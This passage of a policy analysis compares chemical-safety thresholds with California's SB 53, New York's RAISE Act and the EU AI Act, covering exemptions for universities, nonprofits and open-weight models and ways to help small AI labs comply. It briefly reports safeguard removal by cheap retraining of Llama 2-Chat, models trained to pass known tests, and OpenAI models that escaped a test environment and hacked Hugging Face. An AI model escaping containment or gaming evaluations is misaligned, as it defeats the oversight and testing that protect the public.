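Neither the OSHA rule nor the EPA rule covered T2's process, because the company used no listed chemicals and the mixture did not meet OSHA's definition of a flammable liquid. A large company with the same process would also have been outside both rules. In 2002, the Board had studied 167 other serious accidents involving chemical reactions and found that more than half involved chemicals that neither rule covered.

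OSHA's process safety rule would have required a formal hazard analysis, written operating procedures and a review of major changes. A consultant had told T2 that it needed a hazard analysis, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that the company ever did one. The Board thought a thorough analysis would probably have shown that T2 had to test the reaction and the limits of its cooling system.

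Shavell's theory does not explain this accident well, because an owner who stood in the control room already had a strong reason to be careful. The owners lacked knowledge, which larger fines would not have given them. A duty to investigate hazards before production might have provided it, and would have mattered most at a small company where nobody had worked with this kind of process before.

### How well the comparison fits AI

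An inspector can weigh chlorine, and its toxicity per pound doesn't change from year to year. Nobody can measure a model's danger as directly, because training compute is only a rough guide to it and tests can miss dangerous abilities. An AI threshold will therefore be wrong more often than a chemical one, and will sometimes impose costly duties on a small developer with a harmless model.

Chemical law regulates by type of substance as well as amount. OSHA's threshold for ammonia is 100 times its threshold for phosgene. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations for every general-purpose model, which is a little like setting one weight threshold for all chemicals.

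Location also matters less for AI developers than for chemical sites. Eligibility for EPA's lightest program depends on how far a release could travel, and a site's stock of chemicals can explode only once. A thief can copy a model's weights and use them anywhere, so a small laboratory's distance from the public offers no protection. This makes the case for exempting small AI developers weaker than the case for exempting small chemical sites.

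Drug law is a closer match for a new AI model, because the hazards of a new drug are also unknown at first. Any company that wants to sell a new drug has to investigate its hazards, whatever the company's size. But the FDA can rely on decades of experience with clinical trials, while Bommasani and colleagues point to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Drug companies can also count side effects in thousands of trial patients, but no AI developer can run a trial to see how often its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack.

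A defender of SB 53's exemption could add that lawmakers wrote many of these rules after people had died, while the harm from frontier models is still mostly a prediction. That is a good reason to be cautious about requiring government approval before developers can release a model, but a weaker objection to SB 53's full duties, which are far lighter than drug approval.

Chemical law also has two ways to deal with dangers that aren't on its lists. Anyone with evidence that an accidental release of a substance could cause death or serious harm can petition EPA to list it, and the agency has 18 months to respond. A similar process could let researchers ask California to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Companies that handle extremely hazardous substances have a general duty under the Clean Air Act to identify hazards and run a safe site, even if they are below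 every threshold. An AI law could place a similar duty on developers of any size, but the duty would be vague, and a small developer might not know what it required until after an accident.

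## Exemptions for universities, nonprofits and open-source developers

New York and the European Union make exceptions for AI research, much as US chemical law does for supervised laboratories. The EU also relaxes some rules for open-source models. These exceptions depend on the kind of developer or the model's purpose, not on revenue.

### Universities

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York from the state's law to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A separate clause, not limited to academic research, exempts Empire AI, a publicly funded group of New York universities and research institutes that share AI computing.

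The exemption goes further than the relief for small companies. A small company that trains a frontier model must still make the basic disclosures and report incidents, but a New York university doing academic research has to do neither, even if it loses control of its model and someone is hurt. A university in another state gets no exemption if its model operates in New York. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not have this restriction.

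California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year, so the revenue threshold would make it a large frontier developer with full duties if it trained a frontier model, while Safe Superintelligence would have only the basic duties. It is less clear whether the law covers a public university such as the University of California, because SB 53's frontier AI chapter does not define "person".

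The EU's exclusion depends on a model's purpose, not on who develops it. *Article 2* of the AI Act excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A company's research laboratory can therefore use the exclusion, and a university can lose it by using its model for something else. *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies the exclusion by the need to respect freedom of science. *Recital 109*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, encourages researchers to comply voluntarily.

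The limits of this exclusion are uncertain. Under another recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which could weaken the exclusion for a very capable research model. But recitals only help to interpret the Act, and Article 2 itself has no such exception.

Releasing a model can also end the exclusion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, including as a download. Using a model in internal processes essential to a product also counts. The Act's definition also requires a commercial activity, so a university that posts weights online for free could argue that it has not placed the model on the market.

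### How much computing universities have

These exemptions make little difference at present, because no university is known to have trained a model with anything close to 10^26 operations. One of the largest known academic training runs produced Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

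6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a little under two-thirds of the European threshold and about a sixteenth of California's.

Most universities have far less computing power than this. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips for AI research in 2024. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the cluster would need about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations. The Swiss supercomputer behind Apertus has more than 10,000 chips of similar speed and could do it in about nine months, but only if nobody else used the machine.

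A university is more likely to cross the threshold if it uses a company's chips or a large new public computing program. If a university and a company trained a model together, New York's exemption would not cover the company. This may help explain why some academic institutions opposed the RAISE Act even though it already exempted their research. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. Miller argued in *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law* that the state should support "academic–industry collaboration" and protect open-source research.

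Exempting small academic experiments is reasonable, but the compute threshold already does that. If a university trained a frontier model, a thief would find its weights just as useful as a company's. Campus networks also have many users and visitors, so the weights could be harder to protect.

### Nonprofits

SB 53, New York's law and the EU AI Act do not exempt nonprofits as such. New York's definition of a "person" includes any "nongovernmental organization", and the EU's definition of a provider covers any body that supplies a model, whether or not it charges.

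OpenAI's history is a good reason for the rules to cover nonprofits. It was founded as a nonprofit in December 2015 and was still one in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version it initially withheld for fear of misuse. The following month it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money. The nonprofit still controlled that subsidiary when OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. An exemption for nonprofits and the companies they control would therefore have applied to GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

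A narrower exemption, for nonprofits but not their subsidiaries, would probably cover very few frontier models. OpenAI's nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations, roughly the cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 operations at recent prices. Developers that need much more usually have to raise it from investors, who expect a return.

SB 53 may even treat nonprofits more strictly than startups. Donations normally count as revenue for a nonprofit, but money from selling shares does not for a company. Suppose a nonprofit receives $1 billion in gifts, a startup raises $1 billion from investors, and they train identical models. The nonprofit could be a large frontier developer the next year, while the startup would stay in the lower tier. The nonprofit might dispute its classification, because the law does not define "gross revenues".

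### When exempt research passes to a company

Suppose a New York university trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for academic research and then sells it to a startup. Under the original RAISE Act, the startup would have become the "large developer" if the university transferred full intellectual property rights to it and kept none. The 2026 amendments dropped this provision.

The startup would not be a frontier developer under the amended law, because it did not use that much computing to train the model. The university might lose its exemption, since selling a model is arguably not academic research. But the university would then have duties for a model it no longer controlled, while the startup would have none.

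The original clause was also too narrow. Universities often keep ownership of an invention and license it to a company, as Stanford did with the patent on Google's original search method. A university that licensed a frontier model would keep some rights, so the clause would not have imposed duties on the company. A better clause would cover any company that obtains a frontier model's weights and decides how to release or use them. The EU's definition of a provider comes closer, because it includes a company that has another party develop a model and markets it under its own name.

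### Open-source models in Europe and California

The main relief for open-source developers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, is that they do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. According to the European Commission, developers cannot charge for this access. Open-source developers outside the EU also do not need to appoint a representative there.

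All of this relief ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* explains that transparency and an open-source license are not enough to excuse a developer from these duties. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

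SB 53 gives developers of open models the same duties as developers that sell access to models running on their own computers. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment.

Some of those duties do little once the weights are public. Protecting the weights from theft doesn't help when anyone can download them, and the developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer. Risk assessment before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot correct every copy later. California could still introduce an exemption, since the Department of Technology must consider the open-source community's views when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

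### Arguments for and against relief

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* attributes the EU's exemptions to the value of open source for research, innovation and economic growth. Researchers can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission and study how it works internally, which is a good reason to require less technical documentation. But published weights do not show which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, so they do not replace a risk assessment.

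Open models also give more people access to AI. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports a similar argument from the French AI developer Mistral, which says that security teams need models they control because closed models may refuse legitimate defensive work.

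Developers often earn little from open models because other companies can run the same weights and sell access for less. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had revenue of only about $43 million in 2024. Low revenue is a reason to give relief to a small team with a modest model, but a developer that can pay for a frontier training run can also afford to assess its risks.

The main argument against relief for open-source developers is that nobody can recall released weights. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or suspend a user the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

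Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 retraining Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, after which it refused about 1% of harmful requests in their tests. Mistral reports that its Large 4 model refuses 97% of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 51% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That is an improvement in the model as released, but it does not show how either model behaves after retraining. A risk assessment for an open model should therefore cover a version with its safeguards removed.

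Defenders of open models can reply that releasing one adds little danger if people can already download another with the same abilities. This argument is convincing for a model well behind the best open ones, but not for the first open model with a new ability. It is also limited under SB 53, whose exclusion for publicly available information requires a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on the information being available from an earlier open model.

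### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average. The 2026 estimates are higher, at eight months for V4-Pro in US government tests and six to seven months for cyber abilities in Epoch AI's October data. These estimates used different methods, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

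Mistral's Large 4 is a recent example. According to Franzen, it has a trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time, and trained for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip performed between 500 trillion and 2 quadrillion useful operations a second, training took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. The model is therefore probably above the European threshold but almost certainly below California's, since reaching California's would have required each chip to run close to its theoretical maximum speed.

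Mistral compared Large 4 with several open models and one leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5. Graders who did not know which model wrote which code preferred Large 4's on 22% of prompts and Claude's on 78%. A gap of a few months can therefore mean a large difference in quality.

Large 4 is much closer to GLM-5.3, a current Chinese model from Z.ai. Mistral describes the two as effectively tied on a coding index, where Large 4 scored 48%. On a cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 51% and GLM-5.3 scored 36%, though two other Chinese models scored 56% and 57%. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 had 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.3 would have needed almost 15 times that much compute to reach California's threshold.

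The gap gives the public some warning. If a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws in May, companies may have until about November to fix them before an open model can find them too. But the ability is no less dangerous in November, and by then anyone can use it without safeguards.

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), after giving developers, security experts and governments about three weeks to test it. This was a sensible precaution because Mistral could not reverse the release. However, Mistral kept training the model during those weeks, and its score on one coding test rose by 13 percentage points, so some testers may have examined a less capable model than the one the public received.

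### Which exemptions make sense

The table applies each law to a developer in its own territory.

| Developer and model | SB 53 | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private university; 2 × 10^26 operations; academic research only | Full duties | No duties | Probably no duties |
| Startup that buys the university's model and sells access | No duties | No duties | Probably systemic-risk duties |
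| Nonprofit with $600 million in donations last year; 2 × 10^26 operations; sells access | Probably full duties | Probably full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Company with an open-weight model; 3 × 10^25 operations | No duties | No duties | Systemic-risk duties |

If duties should depend on capability, the EU's treatment of open-source models is the easiest of these exemptions to defend. It reduces paperwork for ordinary open models but keeps safety duties for the most capable ones. Its compute threshold is imperfect because a model such as GLM-5.3 may fall below it yet perform about as well as one above it. The Commission would then have to designate that model individually for those duties to apply.

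There is no good safety reason to exempt nonprofits. A research exemption can reasonably spare a university from publishing reports about a model it never releases, but the university should still have to secure the weights and report incidents once the model is above the frontier threshold. The exemption should also end when a company takes over the model.

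## Helping small developers comply instead of exempting them

A legislature worried about burdening small developers could keep their duties in full but make them cheaper to meet, much as nuclear and drug regulators lower small companies' fees but not their safety requirements. It could offer supervised trials, public computing, template documents, free testing or more time to comply. Some of this help lowers the cost of a safeguard, but some of it removes the safeguard for a while.

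### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, on terms they agree beforehand. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or join one. The regulator advises the company on risks and legal requirements, and writes a report at the end that the company can use as evidence of compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, small companies pay nothing except exceptional costs, and regulators have three months to decide on an application.

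The Act's requirements still apply inside the sandbox. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage to other people, and regulators can stop a test if they find a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

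Most countries have been slow to set up regulatory sandboxes. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count that found only one working sandbox, in Spain, which began with 12 high-risk systems. Five other countries were setting one up, and 16 had announced no plans. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that every country has the capacity to run one. A separate EU pilot, described in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, could take up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026.

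The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier gave countries another year, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox, with priority for small and medium-sized companies. The law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) expected that sandbox to open in 2028.

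These measures would save a small frontier developer little. The sandboxes are for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, while the duties to test a frontier model and protect its weights apply to the model itself. The AI Office's sandbox could accept a chatbot that a developer built on its own model. If advice from the sandbox replaced 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, the developer would save $50,000.

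### Evidence from the UK's financial sandbox

The best evidence that sandboxes help small companies comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one in 2015, and companies joined in groups over several years. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses this staggered entry to measure the sandbox's effect on how much capital UK financial technology companies raised from 2014 to 2019. It compares companies that joined with similar ones that did not.

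After joining, companies raised about 15% more capital on average, and their probability of raising any rose by half (from 10% to 15%, for example). They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. Smaller and younger companies gained more, and companies whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the regulator's advice partly made up for legal knowledge that companies lacked.

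Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same sandbox and found no significant benefit to the companies that joined. They matched each of 38 participants with a company of the same age in the same industry. Participants raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the matched companies in 12.8%, but the participants had been ahead before they joined, and their rate fell from 19.6% before joining to 16.2% afterward.

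With other factors held constant, joining lowered the quarterly chance of raising money by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. A 50% increase from 19.6% would be 9.8 points, which is outside that range. Hellmann and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to different statistical models. Their sample is also small, so the effect on participants remains uncertain.

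They did find benefits for other companies. When a start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry about six months later, and more of them raised money after a year. This may be because competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. Small AI laboratories could benefit in the same way if a regulator published examples of safety frameworks it considered adequate.

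Neither result shows much about safety, because both papers measured business success, not harm to customers. A laboratory that has already raised $3 billion also has little need for a scheme that attracts investors. The finding about chief executives is more relevant, since a laboratory staffed by computer scientists may need legal advice more than money.

### Lower costs and waived safeguards

Most kinds of help can be designed either to make a safeguard cheaper or to remove it. Hellmann and colleagues quote a British energy regulator's definition of a sandbox as a trial "without some of the usual rules applying", and some American proposals follow this model. For example, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations.

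| Kind of help | Version that lowers the cost | Version that waives the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The regulator explains how to meet a rule | The regulator suspends the rule during the trial |
| Simplified reporting | A shorter form asks for the same key facts | The developer sends no report |
| Shared testing | A public institute runs some of the tests | The developer releases the model untested |
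| Longer deadline | More time to publish a document | More time to secure the model's weights |

A waiver can be reasonable in finance because the regulator can limit the damage. If a new payment app has 1,000 test customers who can each deposit up to £500, they can lose at most £500,000, and the regulator can require the company to set that amount aside for refunds. Nobody can cap the harm from a stolen model or a pathogen in this way. Most of the victims would never have agreed to take part in a trial, and a small laboratory could not compensate them.

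Testing can also do damage. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

A regulator would also learn almost nothing from a short trial about whether a safeguard against rare disasters is necessary. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year without a particular safeguard, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with it. No catastrophe would occur in 99.95% of six-month trials without the safeguard, and in 99.995% of trials with it.

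The EU's protection from fines is a milder waiver, because the duties remain. It is still poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because it leaves liability for damage as the main financial incentive to comply, and that incentive is weak for a company that could not pay for the damage. If the AI Office admits frontier developers to its sandbox, it should state that the protection does not cover their duties to test and secure the model. The current wording refers to infringements of the whole Act, so a developer could argue that it covers those duties too.

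### Public computing

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the project depends on a later decision to fund it. If it is funded, a consortium of 14 members, including academics, labor representatives and AI experts, will design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and deliver its plan by January 1, 2027. The cluster would have its own cloud platform and user support staff, but the law doesn't set its size or budget, so CalCompute does not yet save developers anything.

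The federal equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024 with computing from government agencies and companies. It mainly serves university researchers. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years, but Congress had not approved one by the end of 2025. Even that budget, about $433 million a year, would pay for only three training runs of 10^26 operations each year, at $140 million per run, and leave almost nothing for the researchers.

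Public computing is much more useful for testing than for training. Suppose CalCompute had 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would provide about 8.8 million chip-hours a year. One frontier training run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or eight years on the whole cluster. If a set of safety tests took 100,000 chip-hours, the cluster could run 87 sets a year and save each developer about $200,000 in chip rental.

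Subsidized training would not make the safety duties cheaper either. It would help more laboratories build frontier models, which may be good for competition but would increase the number of models that need safeguards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Wiener said that CalCompute would be used to research the safe deployment of large models. That would be a better use of a small cluster than subsidized training, if developers could trust its security. Copying model weights to a poorly protected university computer would make them easier to steal.

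### Templates and simplified compliance

Templates are the cheapest form of help, and a good one already exists. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follows both the EU's code of practice and SB 53. It covers how a developer identifies risks, when it tests a model, which precautions it takes at each level of danger, and who is responsible. Anyone can copy it without asking permission. If using it cut the first-year paperwork cost estimated earlier by a third, a small developer would save $70,000 to $190,000.

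Developers may copy the template without doing the work it describes. METR warns that it does not consider the draft state-of-the-art or believe the draft reduces risks to acceptable levels. Some passages are placeholders, such as an instruction to justify the chosen points for testing. An earlier version suggested extra precautions for a model with a 50% success rate on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could copy that threshold without having a test for it.

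Copying a template also creates legal risk for the developer. METR's template commits the developer to a full risk assessment of the most capable model on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. SB 53 requires only an annual review of the framework, but a large developer that published the template's stricter commitment would have to keep it or face a penalty. A regulator could discourage careless copying by leaving the most important parts of a template blank and asking the developer for its own test results and the name of the person who can stop a release.

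The EU offers small companies simpler rules as well as templates. The European Commission's *Article 62* requires the AI Office to provide standard templates when the board of national regulators asks for them. While experts were drafting the code of practice, the app developers' trade group ACT (2024) asked for templates for documentation and risk assessment. Signing the code is voluntary, but CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work than developers that prove their compliance in other ways.

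The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says that small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply where this is proportionate, and may be exempt from some reporting commitments. Letting these companies file shorter reports is reasonable, but if they filed none, the AI Office would be unable to check their precautions.

These concessions also depend on a poor measure of size. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either annual sales of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A laboratory with 40 employees, no sales and €3 billion in the bank meets that test, unless a larger company owns enough of it that their figures are combined.

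### Shared testing

Government institutes already test advanced models. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The code of practice also encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

Sharing tests saves money because much of the cost of a good test is in designing it. If a biosecurity test costs $1 million to develop and $50,000 to run, ten laboratories that each develop their own spend $10.5 million, while ten that share one spend $1.5 million. However, laboratories that use the same test will miss the same risks, and a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass. An institute could reduce the second problem by publishing only some of its tests.

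Based on The Future Society's estimates, free outside tests would save a developer about $435,000 per model, and software that halved the internal work would save another $340,000.

A free test is less attractive if developers must wait a long time for it. A laboratory that spends $5 million a day would rather pay a private evaluator than delay a release by a week. The law should allow either kind of test, as long as the evaluator is independent and has full access to the model.

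### Deadlines and fees

Longer deadlines help a developer spread out its work, but they save money only if the work gets cheaper in the meantime. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but enforcement began a year later so that developers could work with the AI Office on meeting the standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, but the delay does not change the duties of frontier model developers.

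A small developer could reasonably get an extra three months to publish a polished framework, but it should not get extra time to test a model before release or secure the weights, because the danger begins as soon as the model exists.

Lower fees would make even less difference. Article 62 reduces what small companies pay for official checks of high-risk systems, but those checks don't apply to frontier models as such. New York could extend its duties to small developers but charge only large ones for running its scheme, without weakening any safeguard.

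### Which laboratories need a subsidy

A laboratory with $3 billion can pay for its own compliance, and taxpayers have no good reason to help. The case for public help is stronger for a laboratory that has raised $300 million, and a legislature could limit grants to developers that have raised less than, say, $500 million in total. Templates and test software can be free for everyone, because serving one more user costs almost nothing.

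A subsidy for small developers would still need a size threshold, which developers could dispute or manipulate. But mistakes would matter much less than with an exemption. Wrongly subsidizing a rich laboratory would cost the public perhaps $1 million a year, while wrongly exempting it would remove the safeguards on a frontier model.

### A package for a 40-person laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has 40 employees and $300 million to last three years, and spends $140 million of that on training a single frontier model. Under the package below, it has all of SB 53's duties, plus testing, weight security and an annual audit, which SB 53 does not require. Suppose also that a template saves a third of the paperwork, shared software halves internal testing, and the state pays half the audit fee. The costs come from the earlier estimates and are for the year in which the laboratory trains and tests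 the model.

| Duty | What the laboratory still does | Help | Cost that year without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, release reports and records | Sets its own danger levels and follows its framework | Template and an adviser at the regulator | $560,000 | $375,000 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Sends one every three months | Short confidential form | Included above | Included above |
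| Incident reports | Meets the same deadlines as a large developer | One form that every state accepts | Included above | Included above |
| Tests for dangerous abilities, with documentation | Tests every new model before release or extensive internal use | Free software and free outside tests | $1.5 million | $725,000 |
| Independent audit | Gives the auditor full access | Grant for half the fee | $1 million | $500,000 |
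| Security for model weights | Meets the same standard as a large developer | Security advice and warnings about current threats | $10 million | Little change |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Investigates every report | Shared channel run by an outside body | No good estimate | Probably very low |

Excluding security and the employee channel, that year's cost falls from about $3.1 million to $1.6 million. The saving is only about 1% of the training run's cost, so it is unlikely to decide whether the laboratory survives. The time saved may matter more. The Future Society assumed that internal testing would take five people, an eighth of this laboratory's staff, just over five months. Halving that work would free about 13 months of one person's time.

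Security would remain by far the largest expense, and the package does little to reduce it. The laboratory could rent computers from a cloud company with strong protections, but it would still need people to control access and watch for intruders. If a legislature can fund only one large subsidy, it would do better to subsidize security than paperwork, because a stolen model could end up with people who have no safeguards.

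If California gave this package to five laboratories and each trained a model in the same year, the outside tests and audit grants would cost the state about $4.7 million that year. Staff, software and the shared channel would cost extra. The $4.7 million alone is more than twice the $2 million a year that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend under the July draft of SB 53. A laboratory that later raised more than $500 million would lose the grants and free tests, but its safety duties would stay the same.
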